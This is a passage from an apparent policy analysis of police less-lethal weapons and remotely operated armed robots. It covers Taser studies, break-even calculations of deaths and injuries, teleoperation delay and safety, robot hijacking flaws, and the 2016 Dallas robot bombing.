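| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Patrol officers, Tasers | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, firearms | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

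The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among sergeants from the change among patrol officers. It assumes that force in the two groups would have moved in parallel if patrol officers had never received Tasers. For the first period this gives:

(3.12 − 2.59) − (1.87 − 1.62) = 0.28

Patrol officers' use of force rose by just over 10%, though the statistical evidence for the rise is marginal. Taser use rose by much more than other kinds of force fell.

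In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers. The manufacturer had by then added material on health risks and on officers' personal liability for excessive force. For the period after the retraining, the same calculation gives:

(2.63 − 2.59) − (2.03 − 1.62) = −0.37

Ba and Grogger report this as a 14% fall in the use of force and conclude that training appears to matter. It may well, but the table shows that the result is fragile. Patrol officers used force about as often as they had before Tasers. Their use of force fell only relative to that of sergeants, which rose, so the fall is real only if patrol officers' use of force would otherwise have risen in the same way. The two groups' trends before 2010 were similar enough to pass a statistical test in the main model, but 7 of the 13 tests failed in an alternative model based on proportional changes.

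Reporting rules also complicate the comparison. Chicago officers had to report every Taser use, but they had to report a simple hold only if the person was injured or claimed to be. An officer who used a Taser instead of an unreported hold would add a recorded incident. Taser use would still have increased, but police would not be using force on any more people.

Ba and Grogger found no significant change in gunfire in either period, and they reached the same conclusion in a later paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). The estimate for the later period is a fall of 0.016 firearm incidents per 100 officers per month, with a standard error of 0.014. That is compatible with anything from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth, so Chicago's data don't show whether Tasers reduced shootings.

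Smaller studies have the same problem, because police shootings are rare. One study, which Ba and Grogger describe, avoided it by using a training exercise. When a suspect offered potentially lethal resistance, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers turned to their firearms, compared with 7 of 32 officers with Tasers. This suggests that Tasers can replace firearms. But officers in an exercise know they won't be killed, which makes it easier to try the Taser first.

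### The City of London experiment

Britain adopted Tasers in 2003 to give police an option between irritant spray and firearms, according to *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022). Forces later issued them to many more frontline officers. The City of London force, which covers the capital's financial district, let researchers test this wider use in a randomised trial.

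Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, randomly assigned 400 frontline shifts to include an officer with a Taser and 400 to have none, in a trial that ran from June 2016 to June 2017 and covered 5,981 incidents. Compared with officers on the shifts without Tasers, officers carrying a Taser used force 48% more often, and their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used it 19% more often. Across the whole police force, the increase was 23%.

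Almost none of this extra force came from the Tasers themselves. Officers drew them nine times and fired them twice, according to the University of Cambridge. The 48% increase counts handcuffing and restraint as force, so violence did not necessarily rise by the same amount.

Ariel and colleagues explain the result by the "weapons effect", the idea that seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first reported it in 1967, after a laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks with a rifle in view. Ariel and colleagues suggest that suspects become more hostile when they see the Taser, and officers respond with more force. Assaults on officers rose from three to six. Complaints against the police did not rise, and Ariel takes this as a sign that officers were not starting the trouble. He suggests that officers keep their Tasers hidden.

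The assault figures can't support much of this. With nine assaults spread over equal numbers of shifts, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about half the time. In its account of the study, the University of Cambridge defends the doubling by saying that assaults on officers are rare, but their rarity is why six against three is weak evidence. In the blog post *Less than lethal weapons effect*, the social psychologist Benjamin (2020) points out that most of the study's analyses concern officers' behaviour, not suspects', so the proposed cause rests mainly on the few recorded assaults.

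The increase in force is better supported, but it has other possible explanations. Officers with a Taser may feel safer and step into confrontations they would otherwise have handled from a distance. Controllers may send them to more dangerous calls. Randomising the shifts does not prevent this, because controllers assign calls after the shifts are randomised. Officers who know they are carrying a controversial weapon may also record minor force more carefully. Under any of these explanations, hiding the Taser would do little to reverse the increase.

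It is also unclear how far the result applies in the United States, where suspects can already see a gun on the officer's belt. Other British forces were interested in repeating the trial, and a repeat in an ordinary city would be much more useful than further argument about this one. The closest American evidence is indirect. In an economics thesis at the University of Virginia, Podratsky found that giving Tasers to a select group of officers was associated with 38% fewer officer injuries from unarmed assaults. The reduction disappeared when Tasers were extended to all patrol officers.

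The London experiment is good evidence that weapons can add force even when nobody fires them. It can't show whether Tasers replace guns, because British police hardly ever shoot anyone. *The compounding effect*, a study of police deployment, reports 33,351 uses of Tasers and similar devices in England and Wales in 2022/23, including times when officers drew or aimed one without firing. Police fired guns 11 times that year. Even if Tasers had prevented 100 more shootings, over 99% of their uses would not have replaced gunfire.

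### How many added uses would cancel out one avoided shooting

A department can accept some added use and still save lives, because guns are so much more dangerous. Suppose a less-lethal weapon replaces *S* shootings and leads to *A* added uses. Let *D* be the chance that a police shooting kills someone and *d* the chance that a less-lethal use does. Each substitution saves *D* − *d* lives on average, while each added use costs *d*:

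lives saved = S(D − d) − A·d

Deaths balance when this equals zero, which gives:

A/S = (D − d)/d

For *D*, *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) identified 10,615 people whom US police shot and injured or killed from 2015 to 2020, about 55% of whom died. The count leaves out people whom officers shot at and missed. According to *On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force in the United States*, local studies have found that anywhere from 15 to 50% of police shootings end in death.

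*Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* recorded three deaths in 2,348 incidents, which puts *d* at 0.13%. Two of the deaths followed the use of a Taser and one followed the use of a police dog. With *D* at 55%, the break-even ratio is about 430, meaning a department would have to add about 430 uses for every shooting it avoided before the weapon caused more deaths than it prevented.

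The next table repeats the calculation with the rougher Taser death rates from the Reuters count and with the lowest estimate of how often police shootings kill.

| Deaths per less-lethal use | Break-even if 55% of shootings kill | Break-even if 15% kill |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 783 (three deaths in 2,348) | 430 | 120 |
| 1 in 4,000 (all Reuters deaths) | 2,200 | 600 |
| 1 in 26,000 (officially linked to the Taser) | 14,300 | 3,900 |

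Some of the assumptions behind these high ratios are generous. Three deaths are too few for a reliable rate, and the true rate could plausibly be three times as high. The sample also covers only encounters in which police used less-lethal weapons and no guns, so it would leave out a case like that of Phil Grenon, whom police shot after a failed Taser enraged him.

The formula can account for both kinds of failure. If 30% of attempted substitutions fail and officers shoot anyway, the break-even ratio per attempt drops from 430 to about 300. The ratio drops by about the same amount if, on its own, one added use in a thousand provokes a shooting that would not otherwise have happened, so a weapon that makes people more violent can matter even if it rarely does so.

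Applying the formula to Chicago shows why the argument about Tasers has been so hard to settle. Ba and Grogger estimate that after the retraining, patrol officers used Tasers about 0.51 more times per 100 officers per month than they otherwise would have. Suppose each of those extra uses either replaced gunfire or added to the use of force. With break-even ratios of 120 to 430, Tasers would still save lives overall if they prevented just 2 to 9% of the city's firearm incidents. The study's margin of error is many times larger than that, so no one can tell from these data whether Tasers are saving lives in Chicago or adding to deaths.

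The sum looks very different for serious injury. Anyone hit by a bullet is seriously injured, so *D* becomes 1. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* estimates that 13% of people on whom police use a Taser are hospitalised or killed. The break-even ratio is then:

(1 − 0.13)/0.13 ≈ 7

Pepper spray does better, with a rate of 4% and a ratio of 24. The ratio depends heavily on which injuries count as serious. Bozeman's figure of 0.25%, for injuries worse than mild, would put it at about 400. Some people may go to hospital only for a check-up, but hospital treatment is a reasonable measure if the aim is to count people whom the police have hurt badly enough to need care.

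Adding Taser uses while reducing shootings can lower deaths but raise hospitalisations, because a gun is hundreds of times more likely than a Taser to kill but only about eight times more likely to put someone in hospital. If a department avoided 100 shootings but added 5,000 Taser uses, or 50 for each shooting avoided, then on the figures above about 48 fewer people would die and about 560 more would be hospitalised.

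The people saved and the people injured often belong to different groups. If they were the same group, most people would probably accept more injuries in exchange for fewer deaths. The people saved are those whom police would otherwise have shot, many of them armed. The additional people in hospital are those whom police would otherwise have handled with less force or none, and some of them posed little threat to anyone. A department that reports only the lives saved leaves out these additional injuries.

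### When weapons spread beyond their original purpose

Written rules are meant to keep less-lethal weapons from adding much to the use of force. The clearest evidence comes from crowd control, where the rules have worked poorly.

In 2004 the Boston police bought FN 303 launchers, compressed-air weapons that fire plastic projectiles filled with irritant, for that summer's Democratic National Convention. In October they used them on crowds that had gathered around Fenway Park after the Red Sox beat the New York Yankees. Some people were throwing bottles or climbing on the stadium. An officer's shot hit Victoria Snelgrove, a 21-year-old student, in the eye and killed her. Shots from the launchers also injured two other people in the head or face. An independent commission led by Donald Stern, a former federal prosecutor, blamed poor planning and command as well as the officers' decisions to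 fire. The city paid Snelgrove's family $5.1 million.

Boston had bought the launcher in case of a riot at a political convention, and three months later it was available when a street party got out of hand. Without it, the officers would almost certainly not have fired guns into the crowd, so it did not replace a more dangerous weapon.

Similar weapons injured far more people during the protests that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020. Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group, counted at least 115 people across the United States hit in the head or neck by projectiles in the first two months. Officers are commonly trained not to aim there, but they can still hit someone's head if the round is inaccurate or the person ducks. In Los Angeles, an independent review for the city council found that officers had too little training with foam-round launchers in moving crowds.

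In 2021 a federal judge restricted when Los Angeles officers could fire these rounds at protests. A California law in force since 2022 forbids police to fire projectiles indiscriminately into a crowd or aim them at the head, neck or vital organs. It lets police use them for crowd control to defend against a threat of death or serious injury or to bring an "objectively dangerous and unlawful situation" under control, and the second exception gives officers wide discretion.

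Los Angeles therefore had both a court order and a state law when protests against immigration raids broke out in June 2025. Police, sheriff's deputies and federal officers still fired large numbers of projectiles. One hit Australian television reporter Lauren Tomasi in the leg while she was on air. In July, federal judge Hernán Vera temporarily barred the city's police from using less-lethal weapons against journalists who posed no threat. In September, he issued an injunction against the Department of Homeland Security that also protected protesters. The student who lost an eye in 2026 was injured after all these orders were issued.

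A robot in a siege would be easier to supervise than police at a protest, where there are many officers, visibility is poor and there is little time to think. But the protest cases give reason to doubt the common assurance that policy will limit armed robots to rare emergencies. Boston's launchers were also meant for an emergency. Once a department owns a weapon and has trained people to use it, it may also use the weapon outside the kind of emergency that justified buying it.

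### What distance does to the person deciding

Everything so far concerns officers who are physically present. A robot lets the officer stay farther from the suspect, which could either increase or reduce the use of force.

People may find it easier to hurt someone they can't see or touch. The classic evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s. Milgram told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to another person, who was only pretending to be shocked. When the victim was in another room and participants heard only pounding on the wall, 26 of 40 gave the maximum shock. When the victim sat in the same room, 16 of 40 did. When participants had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate, 12 of 40 did.

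Shared responsibility had an even larger effect. In another version of Milgram's experiment, the participant did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 carried on to the end. A police robot might divide the work similarly, with a commander who approves force, an operator who drives and perhaps another officer who controls the weapon. Each could feel that the decision belonged to someone else. The experiments show that distance can matter, but their figures can't be applied to the police, because the participants were following orders in a laboratory and some suspected that the shocks were fake.

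The argument that robots with less-lethal weapons could reduce gunfire rests on the operator's safety. An officer in a hallway with a man holding a knife may have only a second or two to decide, and may shoot because waiting could be fatal. An operator outside the building isn't in that danger, and if the man charges, he damages a machine. The operator can back the robot away, ask a supervisor or wait, so an important reason for using force disappears.

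The obvious evidence comes from military drone crews, who have used lethal force from a distance for more than two decades. Crews may watch a target for days, see his family and then watch the aftermath of the strike in detail. Researchers for the US armed forces compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft between 2003 and 2011. After adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments, they found no significant difference in diagnosed mental health problems.

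That is some evidence that pilots are not completely detached. But because someone might fire too easily and suffer for it later, how pilots fare over their service doesn't show whether distance makes police readier to use force.

Having time does not guarantee a calm decision either. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for more than three hours. The crew was in no danger but believed that American troops on the ground were, and it read ambiguous images as signs of an attack. It played down warnings from analysts in Florida that children might be present. Helicopters then fired on the convoy and killed at least 15 civilians. A US military investigation criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional.

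This case probably applies to policing better than the health statistics do. A robot operator may be safe while colleagues or hostages are not, and can misread a poor image just as the crew did. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Drone crews work under the laws of war, which can allow them to kill an enemy fighter who is not currently a threat to anyone. Police generally must justify force by what the person is doing, and they normally want to make an arrest. A police operator is also usually close by and may be able to talk to the suspect through the robot.

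A drone pilot knows that firing a missile will probably kill someone, but a robot operator who thinks of pepper spray or a Taser as harmless has less reason to hesitate. By the break-even figures for injury, even a small increase in use could cancel out the reduction in injuries. Operating from a distance could make police less likely to shoot but more likely to use pepper spray. Police have used force through robots too rarely for anyone to measure either effect.

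## What changes when a weapon is mounted on a robot

Because there are so few real cases, this section follows one hypothetical use of force and looks at what a robot changes at each stage. Suppose a man with a knife has shut himself in his bedroom, and the police send in a remote-controlled robot carrying a Taser. The operator sits in a van outside.

The biggest benefit comes at the start, because nobody is within reach of the knife. *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) advises officers to delay contact with a person if that makes violence less likely and puts nobody else at risk. A robot such as Spot makes this easier because it can stand in the doorway for over an hour while a negotiator talks through its speaker. Most of the later stages are harder to do well from a distance.

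### What the operator can see and hear

An officer in the bedroom doorway sees almost everything in front of them and can look round at a noise, while a robot's operator sees only what the camera is pointing at. Through a lens that covers 60 degrees, the picture is about 3.5 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres, so a child standing next to the robot would be out of frame. A wider lens takes in more of the room but shows less detail. In a video 1,920 pixels across, a blade 2 cm wide at 5 metres is about 7 pixels wide through the 60-degree lens and 4 or fewer through a 120-degree one, so the operator could easily mistake a phone for a knife.

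Extra cameras help if someone is watching the video. The police trade site Police1 recommends separate screens for the operator and the command post, so that several people can check the picture. Sheh and Mees (2016) added cheap wide-angle cameras to a bomb-disposal robot and complained that few such improvements had reached operational use. The K5 has four wide-angle cameras, which suggests that the hardware, at least, has improved since then.

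A better view may not reduce a remote operator's accidents. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024), 148 people drove a simulated car remotely through a town. When the camera was on the roof instead of at a driver's eye level, people finished most tasks faster and found them less demanding, but collision rates did not change, perhaps because they used the better view to go faster.

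Flat video also makes distance hard to judge. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), an experiment in which people controlled a robot 10,000 km away, two participants had trouble perceiving depth and felt less in control as a result. On an armed robot, misjudging distance by a metre or two can mean that a Taser's darts don't spread far enough to work. Another participant said that controlling a nearby robot felt "nothing like a video game", unlike controlling the distant one. This is only one remark, but it is consistent with the worry that distance makes people feel detached.

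The operator probably hears the scene less clearly than they see it. The robot's microphone picks up its motors and the echo of the room, and simple audio gives little sense of where a sound comes from. The operator could miss a man muttering that he gives up, or someone else crying behind a wardrobe.

Unlike an officer's memory, the video leaves a record. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), in *Axon's Project ION*, recommend that Taser drones film every incident in full. Most of them had sat on the ethics board that reviewed Axon's plan to mount Tasers on drones and robots. Investigators would also need to know what the operator's screen showed at the moment of firing, because it does not exactly match what was happening in the room.

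### Delay and aim

The picture on the screen is always slightly old, and the operator's command takes time to get back:

total delay = time for the video to arrive + time for the command to travel + time for the robot to process it and move

If there is a delay of 300 milliseconds between the robot and its operator, a man walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 45 cm in that time, about the width of his shoulders. A shot aimed at the middle of his body could miss him and hit someone behind him. The operator's reaction time adds to the delay.

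*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested delays of up to 500 milliseconds on ten people driving a simulated robot with a joystick. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings pointed to extra mental effort earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. The paper suggests 400 milliseconds as a maximum allowable delay. That looks too lenient for a weapon, because accuracy had already fallen by then and a shot, unlike a steering error, cannot be corrected. The thresholds are also rough, because the volunteers were few and young and were not aiming at anything.

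Delay is likely to impair aiming more than driving. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), operators guided a simulated robot to targets 2, 4 and 8 cm across with added delay. They tended to overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then correct, and the effect was especially strong in fine tasks. People can learn to allow for a steady delay, but not for one that keeps changing. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of remote driving, says long and variable delay makes it nearly impossible to operate effectively.

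A sensible rule would be to measure the delay continuously and block the weapon from firing whenever the delay exceeds a tested limit. Software could instead keep the weapon pointed at a moving man without waiting for the operator, but that would automate part of the targeting.

American schools are now testing armed drones flown by pilots in another state. Mithril Defense, based in Austin, Texas, is putting drones from its Campus Guardian Angel service in at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The first school is Deltona High School in Florida, where the drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel (Roebuck, 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*). The company aims for its drones to reach an attacker within 15 seconds.

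Processing the video and passing it through networks usually cause more delay than the distance between Deltona and Austin. The cities are about 1,000 miles apart, and a signal in optical fibre could make the round trip in under 20 milliseconds. The drone's speed is more of a problem than the distance. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) gives a top speed in hallways of 50 miles an hour, at which a drone covers 4.5 metres in 200 milliseconds. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that as of May 2026 nobody had used the drones in a real school shooting, and that they could not get through closed doors. The pilots train regularly in real and simulated buildings. This training matters because even with slower ground robots, an inexperienced operator can take twice as long to complete a mission, a state police officer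 told Police Magazine.

### Safe distance and dose

A trained officer adjusts to what is happening, for example by stepping back if they are too close or releasing the trigger when a suspect drops a knife. When the weapon is mounted on a robot, engineers and policy writers make many of these judgements in advance, when they choose the weapon's height and angle, the distances at which it will fire and the amount it releases each time.

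The height and angle of a mounted weapon can greatly affect where its rounds hit. A launcher 60 cm off the floor and tilted up by 10 degrees will hit a man standing 3 metres away at a height of about 1.1 metres, in the abdomen. If he is 6 metres away, the round hits at about 1.7 metres, which for many men is the face. An operator who misjudges the distance on flat video could therefore blind someone while aiming at a safer part of the body. For a drone firing from near the ceiling, the head and shoulders are the closest targets.

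A product's advertised range is a poor guide to safe use. Police Magazine describes a small armed robot called the SWAT BOT, whose launcher fires pepper balls and hard rubber rounds up to 250 feet. Its camera can see up to 35 feet in total darkness, so an operator could fire at something about seven times farther away than they could see. A sensor that measured the distance and blocked unsafe shots would be more reliable than the operator's eye. Friedman and colleagues also call for high accuracy in different weather and for training that covers wind, obstacles and bystanders. They want the Taser locked until a supervisor approves its use.

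Built-in limits could make some weapons safer than they are in an officer's hands. Officers in a struggle can lose track of how long they have shocked someone, but a robot's Taser could stop automatically after a total of 15 seconds. But a fixed limit might also stop the weapon while the target was attacking a hostage, so a policy would have to specify whether anyone could override it.

Tear gas is harder to control this way because the dose depends on more than the amount released. A robot that carries a canister inside and sets it down avoids the risk that the canister will hit someone, as it could if officers fired it through a window. But someone still has to find out how big the room is and who else is in it before deciding how much gas to send.

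### The warning

A robot gives police time to warn a suspect more than once, and an interpreter or a relative can speak through it. The suspect may still not understand, because he may be deaf, drunk or psychotic, and the voice is coming from a machine. Police1 warns that since the Dallas case, a suspect may also mistake a robot for a bomb and turn violent. If he shoots at it, police will learn that he is armed and where he is, but the shooting could endanger a hostage.

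The school drones have far less time for a warning. Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media for *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025) that pilots first sound a siren and order the person to drop the gun and lie down, then use pepper spray if the person does not surrender. But a siren loud enough to disorient someone may also drown out the order. The pilot then has only seconds, over a delayed link, to judge whether the person is refusing or confused. The pilot could also mistake an armed officer out of uniform for the attacker and disable someone trying to stop the attack.

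### After the shot

Suppose the man in the bedroom ignores the warnings and the operator fires the robot's Taser. Officers often handcuff a person during a Taser's five-second shock, because the person can usually move again once the current stops. The robot cannot handcuff him, and if the arrest team is waiting by the van, he will probably be back on his feet before they reach him. The operator will then be tempted to shock him again, even though the safety evidence is weakest for repeated shocks.

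If the team waited outside the bedroom door instead, they would reach him in time, but they would be back in danger, and one of them might shoot him if the Taser failed. Keeping officers away and arresting someone quickly are both good reasons to use a robot, but it is hard to do both with a Taser.

If the officers do stay back, a failed shot would be much less dangerous than it was for Phil Grenon, because police could close the door and keep talking. The irritant powder that made the officers there cough would not have that effect on a robot, though it might coat the robot's lens.

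A robot's operator has difficulty telling whether the weapon has worked. A man lying still may have surrendered, may be pretending, or may have stopped breathing. An officer beside him could feel for a pulse, but the operator has to guess from the video. A robot with an arm can at least move a suspect's weapon out of reach. The state police officer who spoke to Police Magazine described a robot doing this after its camera showed that the suspects in a siege had passed out.

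A robot cannot catch someone as he falls, rinse his eyes, turn him onto his side or press on a wound. The UN Basic Principles require medical help for an injured person at the earliest possible moment, which is hard to provide if officers must first put on gas masks and search a flat. Someone who has stopped breathing can suffer brain damage within a few minutes. Boston Dynamics' *Remote Investigation* puts Spot's operating distance at 1 km, which is more than ten minutes' walk. Medics need to be closer than that, even when the operator can safely stay that far away.

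A workable policy would therefore forbid the operator to fire until an entry team and medics were close enough to help, unless someone's life was in immediate danger. For tear gas or pepper spray, they would also need enough water to rinse the suspect's eyes. Friedman and colleagues also recommend that the operator be at the scene, with a direct view of both the drone and the suspect unless that would be unsafe. In a siege, walls will usually block that view, but an operator at the scene would at least know whether help was ready. The school pilots in Texas depend entirely on people in the building for that.

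### The robot's own body

A robot can hurt someone by running into them, without firing anything. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so speed matters more than weight. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules, enough to cause severe injury. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) mentions a much more dangerous machine, a 275-pound (125 kg) spherical robot that Chinese police have introduced to pursue suspects at up to 22 miles an hour.

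The school drones weigh only 4 to 6 pounds each, according to The Washington Times (2025), but pilots are meant to ram an attacker with them. The table compares the machines at their stated speeds.

| Machine | Weight | Speed | Energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knightscope K5 | 190 kg | 3 mph | 170 J |
| Four-legged robot in Sabouri's example | 50 kg | 7 mph | 225 J |
| School drone | 1.8–2.7 kg | 50 mph | 450–680 J |
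| Chinese spherical robot | 125 kg | 22 mph | 6,000 J |

Energy is only a rough guide to injury, because a drone may break apart on impact and the harm depends on where the blow lands. A heavy robot is also more likely to knock people over. Even at walking pace, the K5 has at least four times the momentum of a school drone.

A robot that pins someone is dangerous at any speed. A 190 kg robot resting on a person's chest could stop them breathing, and the operator would not feel them struggle. Police policies tend to regulate weapons by name, so a department could ban Tasers and firearms on its robots and still have no rule against ramming a person or holding them against a wall. A policy should treat deliberate contact of this kind as a use of force.

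### Malfunctions and lost signals

Barricaded suspects are usually behind several walls, which weaken radio signals, so a robot sent in can lose its link to the operator. An unarmed robot can stop where it is, but an armed one that stops leaves a loaded weapon in the room with the suspect. If it drives itself back out instead, it moves the weapon with no one in control. It is probably safest for the weapon to lock as soon as the link fails, whatever the rest of the robot does.

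A partial failure of the link may be worse than a complete loss. If the video freezes but commands still get through, the operator can fire at a man who has already put down his knife, or at an officer who has just come in to arrest him. The weapon should therefore fire only when the video is live and the operator has given the command. If the link drops during a Taser shock, the current should stop on its own after the normal five seconds.

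Stopping safely is also harder for some machines than for others. A wheeled robot stays upright with its motors off, while a drone has to land and may fall on someone. A four-legged robot can fall down the stairs, and one weighing 34 kg could hit anyone below. Sabouri warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can cause such a fall by making the robot miss a step. That seems overstated for robots like Spot, which balance using onboard computers, and Sabouri elsewhere accepts delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds for ordinary tablet control.

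### Hijacking

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Someone within wireless range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models, and Makris said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

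Ghost Robotics, an American company, has the same problem as Unitree. It has demonstrated a robot carrying a firearm, as Isaacs and colleagues note. In October 2025 the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE reported a critical flaw in the company's Vision 60 robot that could give an outsider full control (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*). INCIBE's 2026 notice of the same name added three more flaws, one of which could prevent the operator from regaining control. Neither notice reported a fix or any attack that used the flaws.

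In an unarmed robot, a security flaw mainly threatens privacy and the success of a police operation, though a hijacked robot could still run into someone. If the robot carries a Taser or a gun, the same flaw could let a stranger shoot people. Unlike the theft of an officer's pistol, a flaw in a common model could also affect many robots at once, exposing every department that owns one.

Police can reduce the risk by loading the weapon only when they expect to need it and by giving it a lock that does not depend on the robot's main controls. An emergency stop should work over a separate channel, since an intruder may have cut off the usual one. Contracts could also require independent security tests and the disarming of any robot with a serious unfixed flaw. Makris cautions that "there will never be a 100 percent secure system".

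Weak security would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. An operator accused of an unlawful shot could say that an intruder had fired it, and if the robot's records were also easy to alter, investigators might have no way to tell whether that was true. Axon proposed identity checks for every user of its Taser drone and a log of everything they did, but such a log is useful as evidence only if someone who takes over the robot cannot rewrite it.

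## Cases in which robots have been used against people

As far as anyone knows, police in the United States have killed one person with a robot, in Dallas. People arguing about armed robots nearly always bring up that case. There are few documented cases of robots using less-lethal force, and most come from the police's own accounts.

### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest police killings of Black men in Louisiana and Minnesota. Around 9 p.m., Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, began shooting at the officers monitoring the march. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, according to *Inside the Dallas ambush*, Police1's tenth-anniversary interview with police negotiator Larry Gordon. Johnson ended up on the second floor of an El Centro College building,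 behind a corner at the end of a hallway.

Gordon says he talked with Johnson for four hours from about 30 feet away, with only drywall between them. He kept moving so that Johnson could not aim at his voice. Johnson was angry about white officers killing Black men, and the two talked easily once Gordon had convinced him that Gordon was Black too. But Johnson also laughed, asked how many officers he had killed and said he wanted to kill more. When Gordon offered him a chance to speak to television crews, Johnson replied that he had "said enough with this rifle".

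The police chief, David Brown, had meanwhile asked his SWAT team for a creative plan that would not put another officer in the line of fire. Brown told CNN that they came up with one in 15 or 20 minutes (*How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way*, 2016). Jeremy Borchardt, an officer who specialised in getting the team through doors and walls, proposed putting a pound of the plastic explosive C-4 on a bomb-disposal robot and setting it off near Johnson.

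His sergeant, Josh Hertel, refused at first. The team normally used grams of explosive, not pounds. According to *Standoff*, a book about the attack (Thompson, 2020), Hertel worried that the blast wave would bounce off the walls and injure officers, and that they would have to pull back so far that Johnson could escape if the bomb failed. Borchardt answered that department rules let an officer use any available weapon once deadly force was justified, and Hertel agreed to the plan.

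Brown gave the final approval. He asked how much explosive the team would use and told them not to bring the building down. "That was the extent of my guidance", he said in DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*. Gordon kept asking Johnson open-ended questions while an operator moved the robot into position. The explosion killed Johnson in the early hours of July 8. It caused only minor damage to the arm of the robot, a 790-pound Remotec Andros that had cost $151,000.

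The department's training papers contain nothing to suggest that it had considered arming the robot, according to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*. But arming it was a smaller step than "improvised" suggests, because Borchardt had already been using a robot on loan from a federal agency to place small charges on doors. An explosives expert told CNN that a pound of C-4 costs about $20 in bulk. Any department with a bomb-disposal robot and breaching explosives could do the same, even if it owns nothing it calls an armed robot.

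In January 2018 a grand jury declined to bring charges. Prosecutors send every police shooting in Dallas County to a grand jury, so the referral does not mean they suspected a crime. A grand jury decides only whether there is enough evidence to charge someone, not whether the police chose well. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that officials refused requests for the autopsies, ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiation, citing the open investigation. Brown described the decision to use the robot in his autobiography but said he had deliberately not looked at the investigative file. Body camera footage came out only in 2021.

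Fortune (2023) called the Dallas killing the only known case of US local police using a remotely operated robot to kill a suspect. The 2026 interview with Gordon calls it the first and mentions no other, and no second killing appears to have come to light since. Because a second killing would make national news, the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that there hasn't been one, but it isn't proof, since no US agency counts uses of force through robots.

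### Whether Dallas had other options

Brown said the next morning, "We saw no other option" (The Texas Tribune, 2016), but Thompson's account shows that the team had considered several options.

- **Tear gas.** Many officers had come without gas masks, and Johnson might have brought one. Gas might also have driven him out shooting.
- **Rifles.** The team had .50-calibre rifles that could shoot through the wall, but did not know exactly where he was and had not confirmed that the building was empty.
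- **A shotgun on a robot.** One robot could hold a 12-gauge shotgun, but it moved slowly and Johnson could probably have disabled it first.
- **Explosives on the structure.** Borchardt looked at collapsing a wall onto Johnson or blowing a hole in one to give a sniper a shot. Johnson heard him trying a locked door, and he stopped.

The shortage of masks was a serious objection at 10 p.m. but a weaker one hours later, when someone could have fetched more. The fear that gas would bring Johnson out shooting remained. The objection to the rifles also applied to the bomb. Two students, too frightened to leave, hid in the building until police brought them out in the morning. A pound of C-4 needed less accurate aim than a rifle, which is why Borchardt liked it, but for the same reason it was more dangerous to anyone nearby whom police didn't know about.

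The strongest alternative was to keep waiting. Borchardt was probably right in arguing that an officer sent down the hallway would be killed, but the police didn't have to send one. By about 10 p.m. the team had Johnson more or less contained. Officers had put up panels of bullet-resistant Kevlar and stationed a small robot in the hallway as a lookout, so they could stand farther back. Police often wait much longer than four hours for someone to surrender.

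But waiting was not safe. Bullets went through the drywall, and the panels were only chest-high. Officers could see only a sliver of the hallway, so they would have had a moment's warning at best if Johnson had charged. *Dallas police chief defends use of robot to kill gunman* (McGurty, 2016) reports that Brown was convinced any hesitation would have given Johnson a chance to hurt more officers. Gordon agrees. He believes that Johnson had come to die and that talking had stopped working, though Gordon kept talking so that the robot could get close.

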